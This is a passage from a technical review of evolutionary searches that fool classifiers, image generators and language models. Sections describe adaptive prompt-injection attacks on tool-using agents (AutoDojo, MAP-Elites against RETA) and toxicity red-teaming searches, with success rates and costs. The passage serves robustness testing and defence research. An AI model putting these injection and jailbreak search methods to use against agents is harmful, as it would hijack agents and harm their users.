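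The 198 pictures may come from only about 25 prompts, because with eight pictures per prompt, a rate above 87.5% means that all eight fooled the classifier. Prompts from the same search also share ancestors, and a word can spread through a small population by chance. Suppose the weather word has no effect, and each generation draws 20 children's words from the parents and then 20 survivors, with repeats allowed. After eight generations, two prompts from the same search will have the same weather word about 60% of the time, compared with 12.5% at the start. If "foggy" takes over in one search, that is therefore only weak evidence that the word helps. It would be stronger evidence if "foggy" took over separately for several animals, but the main text gives only the combined frequencies.

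A follow-up experiment avoids this problem by choosing the words first and generating the pictures afterwards. Zhu and colleagues put the common words into 12 new prompts, such as "an image of dog wearing clothes on a foggy day", and generated 48 pictures. ResNet101 mislabelled 72.9% of them, compared with 29.3% for random words. As a group, the common words clearly raise the error rate, but the experiment doesn't separate their individual effects. That would require prompts that differ only in, for example, whether they mention fog.

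They also searched Google for real photographs with phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day". The classifier mislabelled 42% of 50 such photographs, compared with 14% of 50 found with random words. The difference of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 45 points.

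The photograph test matters because it doesn't depend on the quirks of an image generator. Fog hides an animal's outline, and a stretching cat has an unusual shape, so both results are plausible. But the two sets of photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as the mix of animals or the number of drawings included. A stronger test would match photographs by animal and have people check the labels without knowing which search produced them.

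The same words had some effect on a classifier that assigns people in pictures to one of seven racial groups. It mislabelled 53.3% of 120 pictures made from prompts with the words and 25.0% of the controls. The test treats the group named in the prompt as the correct label, so if Midjourney doesn't follow the prompt, that also counts as a classifier error. The animal experiments have the same weakness, but it is easier to check whether a picture shows a horse than to check a person's racial group.

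### Transfer to other generators and classifiers

A prompt that works only with Midjourney might exploit an oddity of Midjourney's drawing style. To test whether prompts work across generators, Zhu and colleagues evolved 50 prompts with Midjourney and 50 with the open generator Stable Diffusion, then ran both sets on seven generators. Each generator produced 200 pictures from each set, and ResNet101 classified them.

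| Generator that drew the pictures | Prompts evolved with Midjourney | Prompts evolved with Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% | 57% |
| DALL·E 2 | 78% | 58% |
| DALL·E 3 | 63% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 73% |
| Mysterious XL | 80% | 60% |
| Dreamshaper XL | 90% | 80% |
| Real Cartoon XL | 80% | 80% |

The prompts clearly transfer, although the success rate of those from Midjourney fell by 30 percentage points on DALL·E 3. That drop is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The 200 pictures come from only 50 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The margin of error on the 63% is about 7 points if the pictures are independent and about 13 if the four pictures from each prompt always agree.

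The table lacks a separate random-word control for each generator. Random words succeeded about 30% to 37% of the time with Midjourney. If they did equally well with DALL·E 3, roughly half of the 63% success rate would come from the template.

Finished pictures transferred even better between classifiers. Zhu and colleagues made 100 pictures to fool ResNet101, which mislabelled 97% of them. Eleven other classifiers, with several architectures, mislabelled 86% to 92%. Two of these, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, did no better than the rest despite adversarial training, which mostly protects against small changes to pixels.

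Such uniform results have two possible explanations. The classifiers may share a weakness because they learned from similar photographs, or the pictures may be poor examples of their animals, in which case any classifier would tend to reject the label. The pictures evolved against ConvNeXt-L fooled it 77% of the time but fooled another classifier, ViT, 88% of the time. If the search had exploited something specific to ConvNeXt-L, the pictures should have fooled ConvNeXt-L most often. The classifier results fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires knowing what people see in the pictures.

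### A repetition with an open generator

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with Z-Image, an open generator. They kept the original population size, number of generations and mutation rate, and reported a success rate above 84%, almost the same as in the original study. Their experiment confirms that the whole procedure produces errors, but they don't report a control with random words, so we can't tell how much the genetic algorithm contributes.

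They mainly wanted to test newer models that learn from pictures and captions together. They gave 100 of the pictures for each animal, 1,000 in total, to models including CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the caption that matches it best. CLIP labelled only 38.25% correctly. SigLIP2, a more recent family of models, was the most robust overall. Versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial images often did worse than ordinary CLIP across the study's tests, which also included real photographs and pictures with misleading text.

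CLIP's score was low even though the search also used CLIP to reward pictures that resembled their animal. This is possible because a picture can match "a photo of a cat" fairly well and still match another caption better. The score also depends on how many captions CLIP chooses from. Choosing among ten animals is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's thousand classes, and Jia and colleagues don't make clear which they used. They also don't report CLIP's accuracy on plain Z-Image pictures of the same animals, which would show how much of the loss comes from the evolved words.

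Other recent methods give the tester more control over what the picture shows. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses one model to describe an existing image and a language model to change details in the description. An image generator then draws the new version, keeping the layout and critical elements of the scene. This should make the correct label more certain than in a picture composed from scratch. Human raters on Mechanical Turk checked the results. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model writes the prompts, generates the pictures and reads the classifier's confidence scores. It can, for example, draw the same scene in different seasons to test whether the season affects the score. Such experiments could separate the effects of "foggy" and "stretching".

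Some methods adjust numbers instead of searching over words. *SD-NAE* (2023) uses gradients to adjust the vector for the class name inside Stable Diffusion, so it needs an open generator. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) adjusts the numbers from which a generator builds a picture, and evaluates the pictures by validity and diversity as well as by the number of errors. Measuring diversity would also be useful in the genetic search, because 20 closely related prompts may all expose the same weakness.

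The quality of the generators limits all this work. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) used generated pictures to test unusual combinations of conditions and names more controllable and reliable image synthesis as a goal for future research.

### Searches against the generator

These experiments use the generator as a tool to target the classifier. Other searches target the generator itself, looking for prompts that make it draw something unexpected.

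*RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts that produce a target picture even though their wording suggests something else. Fitness is the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and the target. The search starts with 300 candidates, then keeps a population of 50 and selects parents from the best 25. It is more likely to mutate important words, and it measures importance by deleting words, which requires generating more pictures.

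A separate model compared each new picture with 100 descriptions, and the method succeeded if the one correct description ranked first. On DALL·E 2, it succeeded for all ten prompts. That is a small sample, so even a method with a true success rate of 75% would succeed on all ten about 6% of the time. In a larger test on DALL·E mini, an open model, the correct description ranked first for 45 of 50 prompts.

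The DALL·E 2 result comes from transfer. Liu and colleagues evolved the prompts on an open copy of DALL·E 2 and sent the finished prompts to the commercial service, because each account had only 15 free credits, too few to test even the first 300 candidates. The paper doesn't report the total number of queries.

RIATIG also tests the choice of word space on DALL·E mini, using ten prompts for each of three sources of substitute words. The correct description came first for nine prompts with Word2vec vectors, seven with GloVe vectors and four with WordNet. The search considered the top 30 substitutes from each source, so the number of words alone doesn't explain the difference. With so few prompts, the gap between nine and seven means little, but the gap between nine and four is more likely to be real.

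Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, used Bayesian optimisation to find four-token prompts that make Stable Diffusion draw a chosen kind of object. They searched over word vectors, converting each point to the nearest real tokens before generating a picture, and tested only points inside a box around the best one so far. The box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures, and the search restarts if the box becomes too small. Like AWSR, this method can shrink the search space as it runs, but AWSR cannot undo a reduction.

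A prompt succeeded if a classifier recognised the chosen object in most of five pictures. With no restriction on words, Bayesian optimisation succeeded for 18.5% of 400 classes, while a simpler method that makes random local changes succeeded for 1.5%. In a harder version, the search could not use words that already produced the object. Bayesian optimisation succeeded for seven of 12 classes and the simpler method for one. Maus and colleagues chose these 12 from classes that a search had already solved with all words allowed, so the higher success rates don't mean that the smaller word space made the task easier.

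Restricting the words also took many tests. Maus and colleagues had to test each of about 50,000 tokens to decide which to exclude, while the search itself could test at most 5,000 prompts. Measuring words to narrow a search can therefore take more tests than the search itself, though later searches may be able to reuse the measurements.

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combines a genetic algorithm with tree search, and changes individual characters instead of whole words. The genetic stage changes three characters and uses mutation without crossover, because crossover would make the text less coherent. The best results become the starting points for a tree search, which adds three characters to the end of the prompt. The search builds this ending one character at a time, tries random completions, and spends more effort on the branches that work best.

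Both stages search for a prompt as far as possible from the original according to CLIP's text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns prompts into vectors. The search therefore needs no images until it has finished, but it needs access to the encoder, which a closed generator may not provide.

Xia and colleagues tested short prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by one of 1,000 class names. The table shows how similar the altered prompts were to the originals, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated pictures and real ones. A higher FID means the two distributions differ more.

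| Version | Text similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 18.5 |
| Tree search only | 0.622 | 26.7 |
| Genetic stage only | 0.234 | 65.6 |
| Genetic stage with a fixed three-character ending | 0.212 | 110.8 |
| Genetic stage, then tree search | 0.185 | 118.9 |

The genetic stage accounts for most of the change in text similarity. A fixed three-character ending provides about 85% of the tree search's large gain in FID without any search. These results also provide little evidence about errors in natural conditions. If a search changes characters inside a class name, the generator may no longer recognise the word, and it isn't clear what picture it should have drawn.

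### What closed systems add and take away

The studies differ greatly in how many pictures they need. The last column shows what each search would have cost at DALL·E 3's price.

| Study | Generator used in the search | Pictures per search | Cost at $0.12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Midjourney (closed) | About 1,280 | About $154 |
| RIATIG | Open models | Not reported; at least 300 | At least $36 |
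| Maus and colleagues | Stable Diffusion (open) | Up to 25,000, or 50,000 for the hardest task | Up to $3,000 or $6,000 |
| CAHS-Attack | None until the search has finished | 0 | $0 |

Maus and colleagues used an open generator because testing DALL·E 2 systematically could have been too expensive. The experiments on closed systems are therefore either small, like the one by Zhu and colleagues, or indirect, like RIATIG.

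The Midjourney experiment shows that a genetic search can work through a commercial service without gradients and at a moderate price. But Midjourney only generated the images, and the target model was ResNet101, which anyone can download and examine. None of these studies evolved prompts directly against a closed target model, so they provide no direct evidence about how many queries that would take.

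Results from a closed generator are also harder to interpret. With an open generator, a tester can fix the random numbers used to start each picture, so that two runs differ only in their prompts. If a service doesn't allow this, the tester has to pay for more pictures per prompt to get an equally clear comparison. A provider could also change its model without changing the name, and if that happened during a search, a rise in the success rate might come from the update. Zhu and colleagues don't give a version number for Midjourney in the main text, so another team couldn't be sure of testing the same system.

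Providers also retire models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder*, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were due to shut down on May 12, 2026, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirms that developers lost access earlier this year. Nobody can now repeat those two rows of the transfer table through OpenAI's developer service. The replacements may not last long either, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists older GPT Image models for removal on December 1, 2026, six months after the announcement. If researchers publish every picture with its prompt, others can still check the labels and run new classifiers on the pictures after the generator is gone.

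## Robustness tests of language models by evolutionary search

The searches described so far build new candidates by changing single words, tokens or characters. In several 2026 studies of language models, a second language model, the proposer, reads earlier candidates, often with their scores, and writes whole new versions. This replaces random mutation and crossover, but the search still sends every candidate to the target model, scores the result and selects which candidates to build on.

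Suppose the target is a sentiment classifier and the original review is "The plot is dull". A word-level search can swap "dull" for "tedious" or "slow". A proposer can return "Nothing much happens for two hours", which should get the same label but shares no words with the original. It can also merge two candidates into one grammatical sentence, while ordinary crossover may separate words that belong together.

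*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as an evolutionary search of this kind. The population is a ranked list of earlier candidates, and the fitness is the success rate. The proposer revises or combines entries, so the program needs no separate mutation or crossover step.

### A word space without a list

A proposer has no fixed word list and can write almost any token next, but it gives most tokens a tiny probability. Suppose a text fools the target only if it contains three particular words, and the proposer gives each a 1% chance in its position. It will write all three about once in a million attempts, so 2,000 proposals have a 0.2% chance of including one that works. If the search instead drew each word at random from a list of eight that included the right one, one text in 512 would contain all three, and 2,000 texts would have a 98% chance of including one.

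This concentration saves queries when the target's errors occur in fluent text, because the search rarely tries nonsense. It is a disadvantage when the errors occur in odd text. For example, extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to the token sequences that GCG finds with gradients, and a proposer would almost never write such sequences.

The proposer's probabilities also come from its own training, which has little to do with the target's weaknesses. In this respect they resemble the fixed synonym filters. They adapt to the target only if earlier scores change the proposer's output. Otherwise, the search is no better than generating many independent candidates and keeping the best.

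### MAP-Elites

A proposer given only the most successful candidates may keep producing variants of the same idea. MAP-Elites prevents this by sorting candidates into a grid by chosen features, such as length, and keeping the best candidate in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre candidate can survive if nothing similar scores higher.

In the earlier example with two cats, deleting the words of the worst prompt ruled out the two best prompts, the white cat in fog and the black cat in the dark. A grid with one cell for each colour would keep both. But if the grid sorted prompts by length, they might fall into the same cell, and only one would be kept. MAP-Elites therefore preserves variety only in the features the tester has chosen.

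He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites in one of six attacks on RETA, the defence they present in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the hidden text based on the agent's responses.

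The genetic search sorts candidates by length and diversity, with five ranges for each, and keeps two separate populations, which gives 50 cells in total. The proposer writes up to four candidates at a time, and another language model scores each result from 0 to 10. With a limit of 200 runs of the agent per case, each cell would receive four candidates if they spread evenly. But the search draws 70% of its parents from an archive of the 25 best candidates, so it concentrates on high scorers.

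He and colleagues tested each attack on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents use tools for tasks such as banking. The table gives each attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B with no defence, with the earlier defence MetaSecAlign, and with RETA. Both defences train the model to resist injections.

| Attack | Query budget per case | No defence | MetaSecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
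| Genetic search with MAP-Elites | 200 | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoInject | 260 | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Strategy | No total given | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| TAP | No total given | 25.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| PISmith | 80 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 80 | 17.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The genetic search was the strongest attack in all three conditions. But it had a larger budget than PISmith and RL-Hammer, and He and colleagues didn't run it without the grid, so the result doesn't show whether keeping varied candidates helped.

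Each of the 40 cases counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the searches seem to vary. AutoInject succeeded on 45.0% of cases when a filter called PIGuard screened the agent's data and on 35.0% without a defence. A filter that only screens out suspicious text shouldn't make an attack easier, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

The choice of cases raises a bigger doubt about the undefended results, because He and colleagues selected cases in which at least one of six fixed attacks had already worked on the undefended model. Rerunning those six attacks should succeed on all 40 cases with at most six runs each, while the genetic search succeeded on 23 with up to 200 runs each. An adaptive search can do worse than a short list of known attacks, so a tester should try the list first.

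He and colleagues also tested whether a lack of variety matters for training. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful attacks from RL-Hammer, which mostly repeated two patterns. These narrow examples helped overall, as the average success rate of five unseen families of attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. That does not fit their conclusion that the training failed to generalise, although the success rate of one unseen family did rise from 25.7% to 30.7%.

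### Grouping prompts into species

ToxSearch-S preserves variety by dividing the population into species, which are groups of similar prompts. In the first version, which Shelar and Desell (2026) describe in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, the best prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins a species if its distance from the leader is below 0.25. The distance is

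0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in the responses' moderation scores.

If two prompts differ by 0.2 in meaning and 0.3 in their scores, the weighted distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23, so they belong to the same species. Prompts that fit no species go into a reserve pool and can later start a new species.

If a species supplies parents but doesn't improve for seven generations, the search freezes it. A frozen species no longer supplies parents, but its prompts stay in an archive. Freezing is more cautious than AWSR, which can delete a word after a single bad score. It also saves queries, because the search stops testing variations on prompts that no longer improve.

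The fitness is the toxicity score that Google's Perspective API, an automatic moderation service, gives the target's response. Over five runs of 50 generations, the highest score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. Shelar and Desell also mention a maximum of 1.0 with species, which contradicts the 0.73 figure. Both versions ran for the same number of generations, but they don't report how many queries each version made.

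*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with ten runs for each of four ways to form species and ten for a control without species. Each run had a fixed budget of 2,000 different prompts. Llama 3.1 8B served as both proposer and target, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the responses for illicit content.

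They measured similarity between prompts either with sentence vectors or with a model that judges whether one text implies another. They then grouped the prompts into species either around a leader or by density, which links prompts through chains of neighbours. If A is close to B and B is close to C, density grouping can put all three in one species even if A and C have little in common.

| Similarity and grouping | Average fitness of the best 50 prompts (median run) | Number of species (median run) |
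|---|---|---|
| No species | 0.60 | – |
| Sentence vectors, leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Sentence vectors, density | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, density | 0.80 | 2 |

All four versions with species had a higher median than the control. But the last version tied for the highest fitness even though it typically had only two species, one of which held more than 99% of the grouped prompts. Some of the advantage over the control may therefore come from differences other than the grouping into species, such as which prompts the search keeps and which can become parents.

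The difference between density and leader grouping is also uncertain. The estimated gain in fitness from density grouping over leader grouping was 0.05 with sentence vectors (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (95% interval from just below zero to 0.32).

More species didn't reliably make the best prompts more varied, and their diversity fell during the search in every version. The clearest benefit was a wider range of topics. In the highest score range, from 0.9 to 1.0, density grouping with sentence vectors produced 21 species covering 20 topics. With implication, 70 prompts outside any species covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt. Counting successful prompts would have made the implication search look more productive, although it found fewer kinds of failure.

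### Diagnosis with a small budget

AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, also tests agents against prompt injection. It tries to save queries by having a language model explain earlier results before proposing a new candidate. In each iteration, the model reads the five best candidates and their scores, suggests why they worked or failed, and then writes one new candidate. The search tests this candidate on several user requests and counts how often the agent carries out the hidden instruction. It stops after six iterations.

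They argue that six are enough because the search starts from existing attacks, each new candidate follows a diagnosis, and the program forces a change of approach when progress stops. The proposer was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main comparison targeted GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten defences.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo. For the earlier adaptive attacks, the table gives the best of four methods that had the same number of target runs as AutoDojo.

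| Defence | Fixed attack | Best earlier adaptive attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 43.3% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |

The fixed attack's lowest rate across three types of task was 43.3%, so its overall rate must be at least that high. AutoDojo more than doubled the best earlier adaptive result in the first two rows, but the fixed attack also beat all four earlier methods there. Two of those four train a model by reinforcement learning and may need far more runs than six iterations provide. The comparison shows that AutoDojo works well with few runs, but gives little evidence of how it would rank if every method had many more.

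The PIGuard result is the stronger evidence for adaptive testing, because a developer who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the filter stopped everything. The effect was much smaller on the other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 4.6%, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defence.

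It is less clear that the diagnosis explains AutoDojo's results. AutoDojo starts from the output of two of the rival attacks, and it is unclear whether the equal budget includes the work of producing that output. Ma and colleagues also varied the proposer, the number of iterations and the amount of feedback, but they list no test without the diagnosis. Such a test would give the same proposer the same starting material and number of tokens, and ask it to write candidates directly.

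### Proposed edits beside word and character search

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both proposed edits and greedy searches against Jev, a language model that returns a probability, an option or a level on a scale instead of text. The benchmark has 862 questions, many of them ordinary classification tasks such as sorting customer requests. Hu and colleagues counted an attack only if Jev had originally answered correctly and the edit left the correct answer unchanged.

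| Edit | Query budget per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy character changes | 1,024 | 24.1% |
| Greedy word substitution | 256 | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 64 | 8.0% |
| Added context from a proposer | 96 | 67.5% |

Identical requests without any edit produced errors only 0.17% of the time, so random variation in Jev's answers can't explain these rates.

Added context probably has a large lead mainly because the search is allowed to add new text, which gives it a much larger word space. The lead doesn't show that a proposer searches better than a word-level method, since the paraphrases also came from a language model and did no better than word substitution.

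Searching with proposals took far fewer queries. The character search made 633,022 queries for 822 questions, about 770 each. The other eleven methods, most of which use a proposer, made 381,284 queries for 6,980 combinations of question and method, about 55 each. Part of this gap comes from the eleven methods' smaller budgets.

Hu and colleagues also compared the full search with a single proposal. On 465 combinations of question and method, a single proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. The search succeeded within 24 queries, roughly the first round, on 29.0% of the combinations. The proposer gets no feedback on its candidates until that round ends, so about half of the gain may come just from trying more candidates.

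If each proposal had an independent 13.1% chance of success on every question, at least one of 24 would succeed about 97% of the time. The much lower figure of 29.0% suggests that some questions are easy to attack and others withstand nearly every proposal. If so, more proposals of the same kind would help little, and the feedback in later rounds could matter more. A control with the full budget but no feedback would measure how much the feedback helps.

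### Equal queries and equal cost

None of these studies compares a proposer with a word-level genetic algorithm at equal total cost. Their comparisons hold different things constant:

| Study | Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelar and Desell (larger experiment) | The same search without species | Target queries, proposer, starting prompts | Rules for keeping prompts and choosing parents |
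| He and colleagues | Five other adaptive attacks | Cases | Target queries, cost of proposing or training |
| Ma and colleagues | Four other adaptive attacks | Target runs | Starting material, cost of proposing or training |
| Hu and colleagues | Greedy character and word searches | Target model, source questions | Target queries, permitted edits, cost of proposing |

A proposer can cost more than the queries it saves. Suppose each call to GPT-6 Astra as a proposer reads 2,000 tokens of earlier results and writes 300. At OpenAI's listed prices, the call costs 3.5 cents. A query to Astra as the target, with a 300-token review and a five-token answer, costs about a third of a cent, so each proposal must save about 11 queries to break even. If the target is instead GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much, each proposal must save more than a thousand. With Luna as the proposer and Astra as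 the target, a proposal costs only about a tenth as much as a query.

In Shelar and Desell's larger experiment, each run that grouped prompts into species took a median of 18 to 22 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 32 to 40 seconds per tested prompt. This time includes writing and grouping the prompts, as well as querying the target.

Even a comparison that gives every method the same total resources should include proposals generated independently, without feedback. Otherwise, a good result could come mostly from the proposer's general writing ability rather than from evolution.

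### When the search exploits its scorer

An evolutionary search selects the candidates that an automatic scorer rates highest, including any it rates highly by mistake. Suppose 0.5% of 2,000 candidates cause real failures and the scorer also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The search records about 10 real failures and 20 false ones. If it builds its next candidates from all 30, two-thirds of the parents are false failures, and the scorer may misjudge their descendants in the same way.

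Random variation has a similar effect. Suppose 2,000 prompts all have a true average score of 0.50, but individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best score will be about 0.84, and the best 50 will average about 0.73. Shelar and Desell use the average of the best 50 as their main result. Their control has the same bias, so the comparison is still useful, but the absolute scores probably exaggerate how badly the target would do if the same prompts were run again. They list repeated sampling of responses as future work.

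*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the quality of a species as the fitness of its best member, so a single lucky high score raises the quality of the whole species. Retesting each species' best member with new responses would reduce this problem.

A moderation score can also be misleading because it describes the content of a response, so a refusal that discusses the forbidden subject may score high even though the target behaved correctly. ToxSearch-S multiplies the score of a detected refusal by 0.85, but a refusal that scored 0.90 would keep 0.765 and still outrank a real failure that scored 0.75. The scorer may also change during a study. Shelar and Desell used a name for OpenAI's moderation model that always points to the latest version, so they had to assume that the scores stayed comparable.

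He and colleagues use a language model's score to guide the search, but a program checks whether the agent actually completed the hidden task. A mistaken score can therefore waste queries, but it doesn't add a false success. EOGen, which searches for prompts that produce very long outputs, relies less on a judge because it can count tokens.

In JevAdvBench, the search measures how far Jev's answer moves from the reference answer, but it can't check whether an edit has changed the correct answer. A later review kept only 72% of the edited questions. For one method, which adds new options meant to be wrong, the review kept 19% of the questions, and the method's success rate fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. Most of its apparent successes had come from options that restated the correct answer, so Jev was right to choose them.

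Language models also carried out this review, in three stages. The second stage applied stricter criteria to every edit that had fooled any of the tested models, since those edits can inflate the success rate. An edit was then removed only if a model from another provider agreed, which reduces the risk of one model's biases determining the result. Models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that a person would agree.

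## Human judgements of the inputs found, and their use in defence

An attack's success rate includes every change in the model's answer, even when the new answer is correct because the edits changed the text's meaning. In one example from Zang and colleagues, a review called a film one of the worst of its genre. The genetic search changed "worst" to "biggest" and "bright" to "glittering". The classifier's answer switched from negative to positive, and some readers would probably also judge the edited review positive.

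A search selects for changes like this because they move the model's confidence further than true synonyms do. Suppose 5% of the permitted texts should get a new label, and a fairly good classifier switches its answer on 90% of those and on only 2% of the rest. About 70% of the "successes" would be texts the classifier labelled correctly.

The risk of changing a text's meaning grows with the number of generations. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues can replace the same word several times. Each new word must be close to the current one but need not be close to the original. When they linked every word to its neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words were connected, directly or through other words, in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

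### Whether readers keep the original label

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered film reviews to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was positive or negative. The original label matched 92.3% of the responses, but this figure doesn't show how many reviews most volunteers got wrong. If every volunteer labelled every review, 154 of the 2,000 responses were wrong. The majority could still have been right about every review if these errors were spread evenly, or wrong about as many as 14 if they were concentrated in a few. The volunteers didn't label unaltered reviews, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were caused by the changes.

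Zang and colleagues made that comparison by having three paid workers vote on the sentiment of 200 altered SST sentences per attack. A sentence counted as valid if the vote matched its original label. The last two columns below show validity multiplied by the attack's success rate, which estimates how many of every 100 attacked sentences yielded a valid sentence that the model misclassified.

| Attack | Valid, BiLSTM | Valid, BERT | Valid errors per 100, BiLSTM | Valid errors per 100, BERT |
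|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original sentences) | 90.0% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Genetic algorithm, word vectors | 65.5% | 74.5% | 44 | 49 |
| PWWS, WordNet | 72.0% | 66.5% | 53 | 43 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 70.5% | 72.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Genetic algorithm, looser word filter | 59.5% | 56.5% | 54 | 47 |

All the attacks lowered validity significantly, but the differences between the three standard attacks weren't significant. HowNet's much longer lists therefore didn't produce noticeably more invalid texts than the word vectors did. The particle swarm still led after the correction.

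The looser filter allows the genetic algorithm more neighbours in its word space, including more distant ones. Against BERT, it raised the success rate by 17 percentage points but cut validity by 18, so the estimated number of valid errors fell slightly. The increase in success rate came entirely from texts that readers no longer gave the original label. Against the BiLSTM, validity fell by only six points, which could be chance with 200 texts, and the number of valid errors rose. Limiting the word space can therefore protect a text's meaning as well as save queries, and relaxing the limits doesn't always find more valid errors.

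The 92.3% for IMDB is much higher than any of these rates. The studies used different raters and counted agreement differently, but text length probably matters too. A 100-word review usually expresses its opinion several times, so one bad substitution rarely reverses it. SST sentences average 17 words, and their sentiment may depend on a single adjective.

### Keeping the meaning as well as the label

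An altered text can keep its label but lose much of its meaning. Alzantot and colleagues also asked volunteers to rate how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that similarity is the wrong thing to ask about, because two texts that differ by a few words look similar even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. The IMDB reviews altered by the genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, and the texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28.

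An automatic grammar checker found that 32% of the genetic algorithm's texts and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals. Judges shown a mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people generally agreed that the changed text kept its meaning. Each new word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the word it replaced, the whole text needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and the changes could not introduce any errors that the grammar checker detected. The table shows the results against BERT.

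| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Success, before and after | Success with only the word limit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% | 52.9% |

The limit on individual words, which defines the word space, had the largest effect on the success rate. Removing only the limit on whole texts raised the rate to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it by about one percentage point.

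The choice of search made far less difference. On the short reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict limits, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's ranking. With the smaller word space, the genetic algorithm's average number of queries rose from 3,226 to 4,432, while the ranking method's fell from 77 to 27. If these averages include failed attacks, that would explain the rise, because a genetic search that fails runs through all its generations.

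Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. But their standard is stricter than needed to keep the correct answer unchanged. Changing "pie" to "ham" in a review alters its meaning but not its sentiment, so the standard also excludes some real model errors. A substitution can also preserve meaning but change the correct answer. They give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. To check whether a substitution is valid, a tester therefore has to ask people the same question that the model is supposed to answer.

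### Ratings of the animal pictures

Zhu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each picture showed the intended animal. Fifty pictures came from a search that included the CLIP likeness term in its fitness function, and 50 came from a search that left it out. Both searches stopped when the success rate passed 70%. The average rating was 8.1 (± 0.6) with the term and 3.3 (± 1.0) without it.

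The low rating without the term suggests that many of those pictures barely showed the animal, so a classifier that labels them as something else may not be wrong. Deleting words from the worst prompt could add to this problem. If fitness depends only on the success rate, the worst prompt is the one whose animal the classifier recognises most easily, so AWSR tends to remove words that produce clear pictures.

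A weight of 0.1 seems too small for the term to have such a large effect. Suppose two prompts both fool the classifier 70% of the time, but one has a CLIP similarity of 0.30 and the other 0.20. Their fitness values are 0.73 and 0.72. The search makes two fitness-weighted draws per generation, one for parents and one for survivors. If both kinds of prompt start out equally common, and we ignore crossover and mutation, the kind with the higher similarity would make up only about 55% of the population after eight generations.

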